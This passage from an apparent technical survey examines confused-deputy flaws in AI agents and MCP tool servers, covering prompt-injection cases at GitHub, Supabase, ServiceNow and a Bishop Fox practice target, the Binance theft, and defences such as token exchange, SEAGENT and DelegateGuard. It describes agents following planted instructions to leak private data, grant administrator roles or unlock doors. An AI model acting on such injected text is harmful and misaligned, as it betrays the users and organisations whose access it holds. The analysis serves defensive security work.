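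In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a later, narrower safeguard: its server would inspect tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This should stop an agent from pasting a credential into a public issue, but it would have let through the most personal details in Invariant's demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move abroad looks like ordinary text.

The company General Analysis demonstrated a similar leak from a database hosted by Supabase. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes the setup. The attacker's text was stored in the database's data fields, and a developer read those fields with an agent in Cursor, a code editor. The agent had the developer's access, so it could fetch private data and write it back into a text field the attacker could see.

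The database in the demonstration used row-level security, which limits the rows that each user may read, but the developer's agent could still read the private data. As at Tymshare, the system checked the permissions of the program making the request, which exceeded those of the person who had chosen the target. Nothing checked whether the agent was about to write data from a private table into a field that an outsider could read.

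Supabase's engineers responded by working on finer permissions for access tokens, which would let a developer choose which services a model could reach and whether it could write to them or only read. They were also working on warnings in the documentation and on detecting injected prompts, although they acknowledged that detection would be imperfect. A read-only token would have stopped this leak by blocking the write. The agent would still have read the private data, however, and could have leaked it through any other tool that could send or publish text.

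In the GitHub case, the user's request did not need any private data, and the Supabase developer's request probably didn't either. Lowering the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text would have blocked a genuine supplier's invoice, but it would have hardly interfered with what these users wanted to do. An agent that has read a stranger's bug report can still summarize it without access to private repositories.

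### A practice target and two cases from January 2026

The security firm Bishop Fox built a customer-support agent as the target for a hacking exercise, so no vendor had to patch anything and no real customers were at risk. In Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, the attacker has an ordinary customer account and adds text to other customers' support tickets. The agent acts on that text with its own privileges, and the attacker eventually gains the role of a support agent and compromises other customers' accounts. The testers got the model to perform some actions even though it had correctly identified them as malicious or unauthorized.

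Two of the missing checks were unrelated to language models. The system let customers edit tickets that were not theirs, and one of its internal services exposed sensitive keys. An attacker could also bypass the model and send privileged commands straight to the MCP server. A more resistant model would not help there, because the server lacked authorization. Bishop Fox recommends giving each agent only the tools for its task, limiting destructive actions taken without human approval, and allowing network traffic only to approved destinations. These measures would limit the damage from a confused agent, but the system also needed an ownership check on tickets, like the one Quarkslab added for patient records.

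Bishop Fox also lists two cases from January 2026 that involved real products. In one, the attacker's text arrived in a Google Calendar invitation, and the agent used its access to the user's calendar to expose information about private meetings and create deceptive calendar activity in the user's name. In the other, a user clicked a legitimate Microsoft link, after which Copilot silently retrieved sensitive personal data and sent it out. Checking where the link led would not have helped this user. Bishop Fox names no victim in either case, so neither is good evidence of harm.

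Second-hand lists like this one need some care. Bishop Fox's entry for an earlier attack, ConfusedPilot, is dated August 2024 but describes an agent reaching data through MCP, which Anthropic did not release until that November.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's investigation, which found that the attackers had used one of its internal AI tools along the way. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September, they posed as recruiters and persuaded another engineer to download a coding test that contained malware.

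On October 20, the attackers used this second engineer's computer and the AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, describes the AI tool as the only real novelty. The other steps did not require a model, and Segal says they relied on established methods, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission.

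To call the AI tool a confused deputy, one would have to know that it had permissions the attackers lacked and used them on the attackers' behalf. Constantin's account is compatible with at least three explanations:

- The attackers operated the tool as the engineer and reached only what the engineer could reach. This would be the misuse of a stolen identity.
- The tool had wider access than the engineer and used it when asked. This would be a confused deputy of the same form as the agent that showed salaries to an unauthorized employee.
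- The attackers planted text that the tool read while it was working for the other developers. This would be indirect prompt injection.

Binance's later actions do not settle the matter. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that the company had rebuilt the AI tool, but a company might do that after any compromise. In late November, co-chief executive He Yi said that Binance had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push and would now limit employees to the information their jobs require, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). The statement makes excessive access more plausible, but it was about employees' permissions and did not link them to the hijacked tool.

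The signing service isn't a useful example of a confused deputy either, because the attackers had valid credentials. The day after the theft, Binance's *Security Incident Update* said that the company had found no evidence of leaked private keys, which suggests that the service used its keys on the attackers' behalf. But if every program that accepts a stolen credential is a confused deputy, the term covers most break-ins and no longer identifies a particular flaw.

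*Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that Binance has since hired Mandiant and two other firms to review its security procedures. An investigator could determine whether the theft involved a confused deputy by establishing which credentials the AI tool used and whether the engineer could have reached the two developers' systems without the tool. Until then, the theft is a case of real harm involving a misused AI tool, but only possibly a confused deputy case.

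### Valid permissions and different ways out

In EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations, an outsider could put text where an agent would read it, the agent could reach private data, and there was some way to get that data out. None of these attacks required the outsider to steal a password or break an access rule.

Which check would have helped depends on how the data could leave. In the Copilot and Agentforce cases, the concern was that it could leave through web addresses in the agent's output. A gate like ScopeGate might not catch such a leak, because showing an answer that contains a link need not involve a tool call. In the GitHub and Supabase cases, the data left through ordinary calls to a service the user had deliberately connected, so a list of trusted addresses would have allowed them. An agent that can display links and write to shared services needs both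 kinds of check.

The cases also differ in who could fix them. Microsoft and Salesforce controlled their whole products and could change them for every customer. GitHub and Supabase supplied servers to agents that other companies had built, so whoever configured the agent had to make part of the fix. Mellafe Zuvic found the same division of responsibility in the agent frameworks.

### Why these cases give no rate

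These disclosures cannot show how often such attacks succeed, because they count neither the successful attacks nor the times an agent read untrusted text. Researchers also tend to choose prominent products, and some sell protection against the flaws they find. Companies' internal agents get much less outside attention, and Binance's tool became public knowledge only after a very large theft. A severity score of 9.3 or 9.4 measures how serious a flaw is, not how many people have exploited it.

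There may have been more real attacks than the public record shows, because a hijacked agent can look as if it is doing normal work. Bishop Fox notes that every audit log entry carries the user's name. Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak deserves some weight, because the company knew what pattern to search for. A business that did not know the pattern would see only an assistant reading files its user was allowed to read. However, attackers may seldom bother with prompt injection while fake recruiters and reused credentials still work as well as they did at Binance.

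The published cases may also be a poor guide to what attackers would do. Researchers can leak invented secrets from a test account without hurting anyone, but they cannot divert a stranger's payment as a demonstration. Data leaks could therefore make up most disclosures even if criminals preferred to target payments.

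## Tokens and tool servers between the agent and the service

A tool server can be a confused deputy even when the model calling it behaves correctly. The server holds a credential for the service behind it and accepts requests from anyone who can reach it, much as Tymshare's compiler held the home files license and ran for any customer. If the server uses that credential without verifying which user it is acting for, one user can get another user's data with an ordinary request and no injected text.

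*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the server as both a protected resource that decides which requests to accept from the agent's application and a program that requests access to the outside service. For example, a server for the note-taking service Notion authenticates the application, then calls Notion with a separate token that it holds for the user. The server must track which incoming request goes with which outgoing token.

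### How a program gets a token

Most of this access uses OAuth, the protocol that MiniScope took its permission scopes from. The program requesting access is called the client. It sends the user's browser to an authorization server, which logs the user in and shows a consent page with the client's name and the permissions it requests. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to an address the client registered earlier, with a short-lived code. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to its requests. A token's audience is the service that should accept it. Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, so security depends heavily on who receives the code and the token.

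The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), describes a user's grant as "authority on loan, never authority transferred". Under MCP's *Authorization* (2026), the agent's application is the client and the tool server is the protected service. The application must send its token with every web request, as complete mediation would require. But authorization is optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's machine and exchange messages directly with the application should skip OAuth and take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. Such a credential is close to ambient authority because it is available for every call, regardless of what prompted the call.

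### A remembered consent and a new client

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy problem in a proxy, a tool server that connects many agent applications to one outside service. The problem does not involve a language model. The service may have no automatic way to register new clients, so the proxy registers with it once and uses that client identity for every application. The proxy, however, lets any application register with it through dynamic client registration.

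Suppose the outside service is a calendar. When a user connects an application through the proxy, the calendar shows a consent page requesting access for the proxy, because the proxy is the only client registered with the calendar. The user agrees, and the calendar's authorization server stores a cookie in the user's browser so that it can skip the consent page next time.

Later, an attacker registers another application with the proxy and gets the user to follow a link that starts a login for that application. The calendar's authorization server recognizes the browser and the proxy, so it approves the request without showing the consent page. The proxy then finishes the login for the attacker's application, which can now access the user's calendar.

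The authorization server's record was accurate, since the user really had approved the proxy. The trouble is that it filed the consent under an identity shared by every application behind the proxy, including ones that did not exist when the user agreed. If C is the calendar's record of consents, it checks only that

(user, proxy) ∈ C.

The flaw needs four conditions at once: the fixed client identity, the automatic registration, the remembered consent and a proxy that does not ask for consent itself. The proxy's operator may have no control over how the outside service registers clients or remembers consent. Asking for consent, however, is always within the operator's power, and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) makes it compulsory. A proxy with a fixed identity must get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before it forwards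 the user to the outside authorization server. The proxy therefore keeps its own record, P, and also checks that

(user, application) ∈ P.

The attacker's application is not in P, so the proxy shows the user a consent page even though the calendar would not have shown one. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires that page to show the application's name, the permissions it requests at the outside service, and the address that will receive the result. The proxy must also compare that address with the registered one, character for character. It must not store the marker that lets a login proceed until the user has approved, because an attacker could bypass the approval if the proxy stored the marker when it displayed the page.

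This check still relies on a person reading the page, and under dynamic registration an application can supply a misleading name. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration. The preferred replacement identifies an application by a web address where its owner publishes a description of it, so impersonating a well-known application should require control of its domain. This helps less with applications on the user's own computer, because the published description cannot prove which local program is waiting for the code. Dynamic registration also remains available for compatibility, and the protocol's policy requires at least twelve months before it is removed.

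### Amazon's external ID

Cloud providers had to solve a similar problem long before MCP. For instance, a company that monitors cloud spending needs to read data in many customers' Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. Each customer creates a role, a set of permissions that an outside account may take on, and gives the monitoring company the role's identifier. The monitoring company can take on all of these roles.

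Role identifiers are not secret. A dishonest customer could enter another customer's identifier in the monitoring company's settings, and the company would then fetch that customer's data and show it to the dishonest one. AWS would allow the access because the company was entitled to assume that role.

Amazon's remedy is the external ID. The monitoring company assigns each customer a unique value and sends it whenever it takes on a role for that customer. Each customer adds their value to the conditions of their role. If the dishonest customer names somebody else's role, the company still sends the dishonest customer's value, which doesn't match the one in the role's conditions, so AWS refuses the request. The external ID does not have to be secret, but the monitoring company has to assign it. If customers could choose their own, the dishonest one could enter the other customer's value.

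Both remedies supply information the original decision lacked, which is whom the deputy is working for. The AWS arrangement is more robust in one respect, because the monitoring company only has to label its requests correctly and AWS does the comparing. An MCP proxy has to make the comparison itself, because the calendar service sees the same fixed identity whichever application is behind the request. No later check will therefore catch a bug in the proxy's.

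### Forwarding a token, and getting a new one

The protocol forbids token passthrough, in which a tool server forwards to the service whatever token it receives. A developer might hope to avoid the problems above this way, because the service would receive a token issued to the user and the server would have no powerful credential of its own to misuse.

The Model Context Protocol guidance gives accountability as one of the reasons against token passthrough. The request may appear in the service's log as coming from a source other than the server that sent it. The server may be unable to read a token that another party issued, and so cannot tell one client from another. After an incident, an investigator could have both logs and still not know which application made the request. Passthrough also weakens the server's limits, since a client whose token works at the service can call the service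 directly. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others.

Audience binding addresses the last of these dangers. RFC 8707, an OAuth standard from 2020, lets a client state which service it wants a token for. MCP clients must name the tool server both when they ask for the user's authorization and when they request the token, and the tool server must reject any token not issued for it. A company's payroll server would then reject a token issued for its calendar server. This protection depends on the authorization server acting on the client's statement. Clients must name the tool server even when the authorization server does not support RFC 8707, in which case the tool server needs another way to verify that the token was meant for it.

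Audience binding also means the tool server cannot use the incoming token at the outside service. The Model Context Protocol rules require a separate token from the service's own authorization server. The tool server often gets this token by sending the user through a second consent page, as in the calendar example.

Token exchange, which RFC 8693 standardized in 2020, can spare the user that step. The tool server sends the user's token to an authorization server and requests a new one whose audience is the outside service. The new token can name both the user, whose permission applies, and the tool server acting on the user's behalf, so the service can log both. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the user. This again hides the tool server's role from the service, so a company that wants a usable log should choose the form that names both. The exchange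 works only if the authorization server trusts the incoming token, which is easier to arrange within one company than between a company and an unrelated supplier. The exchange can also narrow the permission, which matters more when one agent passes work to another.

The July 2026 revision applies similar reasoning to clients. A client deals with many authorization servers, and a malicious one might trick it into handing over a code issued by an honest one. Clients must now check the issuer's name if the response includes it, and they must not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another. The Agentic AI Foundation says the aim is to prevent authorization from one trust context being wrongly accepted in another.

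### One server, two users

Suppose a company runs one document server for all its employees' agents. Dana, in human resources, is allowed to read the salary file, but Omar, in sales, is not.

In the simplest setup, an administrator gives the server a shared service account that can read everything any employee might need. Omar asks an agent for the salary file, the agent calls the server, and the server requests the file under the shared account. The document service checks that this account may read the file, then returns it. This is the salary case of Siu and colleagues, with the tool server as the deputy.

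With per-user tokens, Omar's application sends the document server a token that identifies Omar and has that server as its audience. The server exchanges it for a second token that identifies Omar to the document service. The service looks up Omar's permissions and refuses the request.

| | Shared service account | Per-user tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dana requests the salary file | The service returns it | The service returns it |
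| Omar requests the salary file | The service returns it | The service refuses |
| What the service can log | The server's account | The user, with the server acting for them |
| What the server must get right | Every user's permissions for every file | Which token belongs to which caller |

The company could make the shared account safe by having the server check each user's permissions before each request. But the server would then need its own copy of the document service's rules, and whenever that copy was out of date, the server would approve requests under permissions that had been revoked. A shared account does little harm when every user is allowed to see the same documents, such as a staff handbook.

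Per-user tokens carry their own risk. Huang and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorization for later calls, regardless of who makes them. If Dana connects first and the server keeps using Dana's token, Omar's request will succeed after all. In one respect this is worse than the shared account, because the log will attribute Omar's read to Dana.

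A similar mix-up can happen with the server's own records. The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that needs to remember something between calls issues a handle, such as a shopping cart number, and receives it back as an ordinary tool argument. The handle usually passes through the model, where injected text could replace it with someone else's. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, a server must not accept a handle as proof of identity. It should store each record under both the handle and the user's identity, which it takes from the verified token. If Omar's agent then sent Dana's handle, it would get nothing. Quarkslab's fix for the medical assistant worked the same way.

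### What deployed servers do

Many servers do not use per-user tokens. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet. About 41% offered their tools without any authentication, 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the unauthenticated servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records. A fixed key may be adequate for a server with one user, but if several people share the key, it does not identify which of them is calling.

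All 119 of the OAuth servers examined closely had at least one flaw. This result can't be generalized to all OAuth servers, because the tests covered only servers that offered dynamic registration and excluded 316 behind strict corporate access controls, which were probably among the better defended.

Within that group, 114 servers let an anonymous client register any return address, and 72 did not show the user the address on the consent page. Authorization at 81 of them also involved an outside service, as it does with the proxy in the MCP guidance. Several of the proxy's conditions are evidently common, but none of the nine types of flaw that Zhou and colleagues counted combines all of them, so their results do not show how many servers would let a new client benefit from an old consent.

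Padilla (2026) found in *Exposed by Design* that 91.8% of audited servers lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in Zhou and colleagues' data. The two studies located their servers in different ways, and neither figure is the share of servers open to anyone, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run operating-system commands without access controls. Between two measurements three days apart, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared, so the population behind these percentages changes quickly.

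An earlier study, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined source code instead of live servers. It collected 1,899 open-source servers and reported conventional vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model, in 5.5%. Both percentages come from subsets of the 1,899. A general-purpose scanner found vulnerabilities in 42 of the 583 projects with at least ten stars on GitHub. The scanner for tool poisoning took much more work to set up, so Hasan and colleagues drew a random sample of 83 servers and obtained results for 73. The 5.5% represents four of those 73, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

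Half of the 42 vulnerable servers had exposed credentials, such as keys for OpenAI or Google services in the published code. The scanner flagged only 1.4% of the 583 servers for lacking access control. That is hard to reconcile with the 41% of live servers that had no authentication, although the two studies covered different servers and looked for different things. Hasan and colleagues suspect that existing tools miss many security issues, since an earlier study found such issues in 46% of Python packages. A code scanner is also poorly suited to finding confused deputies. The company's document server could be free of programming errors and still show Omar the salaries, because the fault is in which account it uses.

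### Whose permission, and whose wish

A server that handles tokens correctly can still carry out an attacker's instruction. In the AgentDojo rent task, the agent's application could present a token that identifies the right user, has the right audience and includes permission to change standing orders. The bank could log the user and the server acting for them. The log would be accurate whether the agent had raised the rent payment or redirected the Spotify payment to an attacker.

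Surapani and colleagues explain the gap by separating two records that an access decision needs, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the content behind an action came from. OAuth supplies part of the first but has no field for the email or web page that led the model to make a call. A server could add its own rules about individual calls, and the Model Context Protocol guidance lists relying on a token's scopes without such rules as a common mistake. Scopes alone, as with MiniScope, would not distinguish the two standing orders.

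Scopes also tend to accumulate during a task. When a call needs a permission that the current token lacks, the client should request a new token with the old permissions as well as the new one, so that earlier tools keep working. This saves the user from repeated consent pages, but an injected instruction that arrives late in a long task may run with a token that carries every permission the user has approved so far, including some that the agent has finished using.

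## Permission passed from agent to agent

In Dana and Omar's company, employees reached the salary file through one program. When agents pass work to other agents, the last one may have no way to tell who wanted the file. Suppose Omar asks a planning agent for a hiring budget, and the planning agent asks a payroll agent for current salaries. The payroll agent accepts requests from the planning agent because managers also use that agent. It checks the sender, finds the planning agent on its list and returns the salaries. Every check passed, but Omar now has salary figures without permission to read them.

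Karp, Haury and Davis (2009), in *From ABAC to ZBAC*, call this the problem of transitive access and ask whose credentials the program in the middle should use. If the planning agent uses its own, Omar can get anything the planning agent may read. If it uses Omar's, it can do anything Omar may do, even if Omar doesn't want it done. Requiring both to have permission doesn't always work either, because that rule would have stopped Hardy's compiler from recording its statistics.

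### Three parties and an access list

Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009) argues that access control lists cannot produce correct access decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because information needed for the decision is lost from one message to the next.

In the compiler story, the compiler's request to write to (SYSX)STAT looks the same whether the compiler is recording usage or a customer has named that file for debugging output. No access list can therefore allow the first kind of write and refuse the second. With only two principals, this ambiguity does not arise, because whoever sends the request also chose the file.

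Close gives two web attacks as examples. In cross-site request forgery, a page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, and the browser automatically attaches the visitor's login cookies for that site. In clickjacking, a page gets the visitor to click another site's button without realizing it. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* compares the browser to Hardy's compiler because the browser works for both the user and the pages the user visits. Sites usually defend against forgery by putting an unguessable secret in their own forms and rejecting any request that lacks it.

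In a 2009 mailing-list post about messages between websites, Close traced the danger to the ordinary practice of copying an identifier from one party's response into a request to another. Agents do this all the time, for example when they copy an account number from an invoice into a payment call.

### Carrying the user's identity along

Close's argument applies to access lists that check only the immediate sender. It is too strong if it means that no system with access lists can handle three parties, because a system can also keep track of whom the sender is acting for. With token exchange, the token would show the payroll agent that the planning agent was acting for Omar, and the payroll agent could refuse.

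But a token with two names does not show which party chose the file. The compiler could send its own requests under its own name and the customer's requests under both names. Its programmers would then have to label every request correctly, as they had to with Tymshare's "switch hats" call.

Sending identities along the chain also gives the programs in the middle a lot of power. Karp and colleagues describe a US Navy trial in which a user called one service, which called another, and the last service received proof of both callers' attributes. To make this safe, the implementers had to assume either that the user fully trusted the middle service, or that the last service accepted only requests the user had signed, in which case the middle service could only forward them.

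Karp later proposed a short test for the flaw (*Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, 2019). Alice calls Bob's service and names Carol's service as an argument. If Bob's service cannot then call Carol's with Alice's permissions, there is a confused deputy vulnerability. Karp expected people to respond by having Bob's service log in as Alice, which would give it far more permission than the task needs. Others in the discussion found exceptions, such as a service that requires no permission, and Mark Miller called the test a great heuristic but not a definition. In another thread, *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (Miller, 2026), Karp objects that letting a deputy learn what a requester may do can itself be illegal, for instance under HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

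### One ServiceNow agent enlists another

An attack can succeed even when every agent in a chain correctly identifies the user. ServiceNow sells software for managing support tickets and other internal company work. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and hand over tasks they cannot complete alone. In 2025, Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, showed how an attacker could exploit this ability.

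Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and that user filed a ticket containing instructions. When an administrator had an agent categorize the ticket, the agent enlisted a second agent that could read and edit records. The second agent read a ticket that the user could not open and copied its contents into the user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email record contents out of the company.

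Both agents ran with the administrator's permissions, because Now Assist by default uses the permissions of whoever started the interaction. The second agent could do more only because it had more tools. A token naming the administrator and both agents would have been accurate at every step, but the attack would still have worked because the system did not take into account who had written the ticket.

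ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended. According to The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), the company then updated its documentation to explain the risks better, so customers have to protect themselves through configuration. By default, agents published to the same channel are on the same team and can discover each other. Costello recommends separate teams for separate tasks, and human review of each action by a privileged tool. AppOmni also recommends monitoring the agents, for which it sells a product. Separate teams limit which agents a hijacked agent can enlist, much as tool exposure limits which tools it can call. Separating teams does not check whether the author of a ticket is allowed to cause a particular action.

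### Rules about paths between agents

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one agent is itself malicious. In its example, a user installs a third-party web-browsing application whose search agent has hidden instructions to get the front door unlocked before each search. The agent can't access the lock, but it messages every other agent in the system, and the one that controls the lock unlocks the door. A search agent without hidden instructions can cause the same result if an attacker plants the instruction in content it retrieves. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the attack on three agent frameworks.

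The SEAGENT defense builds a graph of each round of work. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and SEAGENT adds an arrow whenever a message, call or result passes between two of them. When an agent calls a tool, ordinary code searches the graph for paths that match a rule. Depending on the rule, SEAGENT can allow the call, block it or ask the user.

The rules use labels, so nobody has to write one for every pair of tools. A tool's labels record whether it deals with something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. Two more labels describe its results: whether they are trusted or unfiltered, and whether they are personal. Agents and databases have labels for trust too. One of the published rules blocks the path

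tool A → … → tool B

if A is external and returns unfiltered results, and B performs a moderately or highly sensitive write or execution. The agents in between do not matter. If a text message makes a phone's messaging agent ask its settings agent to uninstall an app, the graph still links the message to the uninstall tool.

SEAGENT clears both the graph and the agents' contexts after each round. If it cleared only the graph, an instruction that an agent read in one round could take effect in the next with no path in the graph back to its source. When a new request needs earlier material, a model selects it, and SEAGENT restores the text along with its arrows in the graph.

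No attack succeeded against SEAGENT in any of the tested categories, including confused deputy attacks, and it completed about as many legitimate tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier defense, completed up to 34% fewer. However, Ji and colleagues measured protection on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and usefulness on two other benchmarks. The rule above would stop an agent from paying an invoice that had arrived by email if someone had labeled the mailbox external and unfiltered. The usefulness results do not establish how often such a rule would block ordinary work.

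Whether the rule applies also depends on the labels, which a model proposed and people then checked. A company's own ticket system looks local, and if it had been labeled that way, the rule would not have applied to the ServiceNow attack. SEAGENT allows any call that matches no rule, whereas ScopeGate refuses anything its policy does not permit.

### When to check in a long workflow

A chain of agents may run for minutes or hours, and a user's permissions can change during that time. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) compares checking permissions when the work starts, each time an agent accesses data, and before the result goes to the user. In one of Tallam's examples, an analyst asks for a summary of a company's liabilities, one agent retrieves documents, and another combines them. The analyst could leave the deal team halfway through this process.

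| When the system checks | What happens to the analyst's request | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The agents keep reading, and the analyst gets the summary | Later changes have no effect |
| At each access | Further reads fail, but the summary can include what the agents have already read | Work may stop partway and need undoing |
| At completion | The agents keep reading, but the analyst does not get the summary | The work is wasted, and any message sent on the way stays sent |

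Tallam treats the choice as a governance matter but considers checking at each access the sound default. The analyst's case also needs a check at completion, because stopping further reads does not remove documents already in an agent's context.

A check can also grant too much access when it fails. Tallam describes a production system whose gateway was supposed to confine each user to one workspace. When the gateway failed to set up that limit, it fell back to the user's general login, and later requests reached material outside the workspace, even though no attacker was involved. The engineers fixed this by making the gateway refuse the request when it can't set the limit.

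### How many calls follow a revocation

Checking a token at each access may not help if the service looks only at its signature and expiry time, because the token will keep passing after someone revokes the permission behind it. For an agent that makes v calls a second with a token whose lifetime, or time to live (TTL), is measured in seconds,

calls after revocation ≤ v × TTL.

In the worst case, permission is revoked immediately after the agent receives the token. An agent making two calls a second could then make up to 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 more calls before a one-hour token expires. A person making one request every 30 seconds could make only 120. A one-minute token would also limit the agent to 120 calls, but the agent would have to renew it 60 times an hour.

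Tallam reports an alternative by Parakhin, who adapted the methods that processors use to keep copies of data in different caches consistent. A permission stays valid for a set number of executions, n, and then the agent must check it again. However fast the agent works,

calls after revocation ≤ n.

Parakhin found that this reduced unauthorized operations 120-fold. The ratio between the two limits, v × TTL / n, depends on the settings. It also happens to be 120 for the one-hour token above compared with a limit of 60 executions.

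Limiting the number of executions also has drawbacks. The agent must renew its permission v/n times a second, so faster agents put more load on the authorization server. With n = 60, an agent that makes one call a day could keep using a revoked permission for 60 days. A system can apply both an execution limit and a time limit, so the maximum number of calls after revocation is the smaller of n and v × TTL. Neither limit depends on what a call does, and an attacker may need only one payment. Even with n = 1, one call can get through if the revocation arrives between the check and the action.

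### Revoking a chain of permissions

If an agent passes its permission to k others and each has its own limit of n calls, up to k × n calls can follow a revocation. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem with money. An agent with a spending limit of 100 units creates two successors that each inherit the full limit. Each successor passes an individual check, but together they can spend 200. The paper's system divides what remains of the original allowance among the successors instead of copying it.

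It can also be hard to work out which permissions to revoke. Karp and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants Bob to monitor a shared document and asks its owner, Carol, to give him access. The access list now includes Bob but doesn't show that Alice requested this. If Alice later asks Carol to remove Bob, Carol cannot tell whether another person, Dave, also relies on Bob having access. If each permission had a record of its source, revoking the one from Alice would not affect Dave's.

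Such records make cascading revocation possible, in which revoking one permission also revokes everything derived from it. This is difficult because some agents holding derived permissions may be offline and may present a stored copy later. Zhu and Wang's system keeps a lasting record of the revocation and checks an agent's whole line of ancestors whenever the agent attempts a protected action, so it does not need to contact the offline agents. An agent whose line includes a revoked permission can continue only with a new grant from an independent source.

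### Grants tied to a purpose

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, combine limited delegation and cascading revocation in a reference monitor that runs outside the model. Each grant has seven parts:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the holder and p the purpose. The grant covers the kinds of data in L, the operations in O and the destinations in S. The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether someone has revoked the grant.

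In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract, and that agent gives the formatting to a worker. The first agent may read, transform, transmit and delegate, and may send results to the user or to internal destinations. The worker may only transform and transmit, and may send results only to the user. This is attenuation, the handing on of a permission in a narrower form. DelegateGuard creates a child grant only if its purpose falls within the parent's and

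L_child ⊆ L_parent, O_child ⊆ O_parent, S_child ⊆ S_parent, d_child < d_parent.

It then checks every action that moves data. The agent must hold the grant, the action must fall within all of the grant's limits, and every grant above that one in the chain must still be active.

If the contract contains an injected instruction to send its clauses to an outside web address, the worker cannot do so, because its grant does not include that destination and it cannot create a helper with wider permissions. If the user cancels the task while the worker is queued, the worker may still resume and try to send its result. DelegateGuard blocks the attempt because the grant above the worker's is no longer active.

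This also answers the question about transitive access, because the worker uses neither the user's full permissions nor the first agent's. In the ServiceNow case, a grant for categorizing one ticket would not have covered data from another. Provided trusted code had labeled the data, the copy would have failed even if the agent had been allowed to write to the attacker's ticket. In the prototype, however, the untrusted worker declares the labels on the data it sends and could leave one out.

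### What DelegateGuard stopped

DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks in a basic test and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues present this as a check that the code follows its specification, since every attack requested something its grant did not allow. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases. Both models are far weaker than current ones, but DelegateGuard's decision does not depend on the model. Each decision took one to two microseconds.

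Another experiment ran complete workflows with scripted agents and compared DelegateGuard with other defenses. One was an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted destinations. Another was label-flow control, which restricted which kinds of data could go to which destinations. An output monitor blocked any message that contained the secret.

| Defense | Attacked workflows that leaked | Legitimate tasks completed |
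|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Allowlist | 20% | 100% |
| Label-flow control | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

By this measure, DelegateGuard was no better than a simple allowlist. But it blocked ten other attacks that the allowlist let through. In five of them, a worker tried to send data after the user had canceled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination.

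DelegateGuard's remaining leaks all came from the code-review workflow, where the agent's legitimate output is a public comment. Proposition 1 of the paper proves that a monitor cannot prevent these leaks if it permits harmless public comments and doesn't check the content or amount of data. Such a monitor checks only the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and chain of grants. If the worker replaces the harmless text with a secret and leaves all of these the same, the monitor must permit that comment too, and anyone who reads it learns the secret. As in the argument about access lists, the two requests look identical to the check.

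Proposition 1 therefore limits what DelegateGuard can do. Its guarantee comes from a separate safety property. Whenever DelegateGuard lets data move, an unbroken chain of active grants leads back to the user, and no grant is wider than the one before. This holds only if all data movements go through the monitor. Public destinations also need a content check, but the output monitor in the experiment would be a poor choice because it blocked most legitimate work.

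DelegateGuard also depends on the first grant being correct. The grant comes from a trusted component that turns the user's task into permissions, which the prototype does with templates. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to that grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 basic attacks succeeded. The 15 that still failed were attempts to act after a revocation.

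## Pages and files that change between reading and acting

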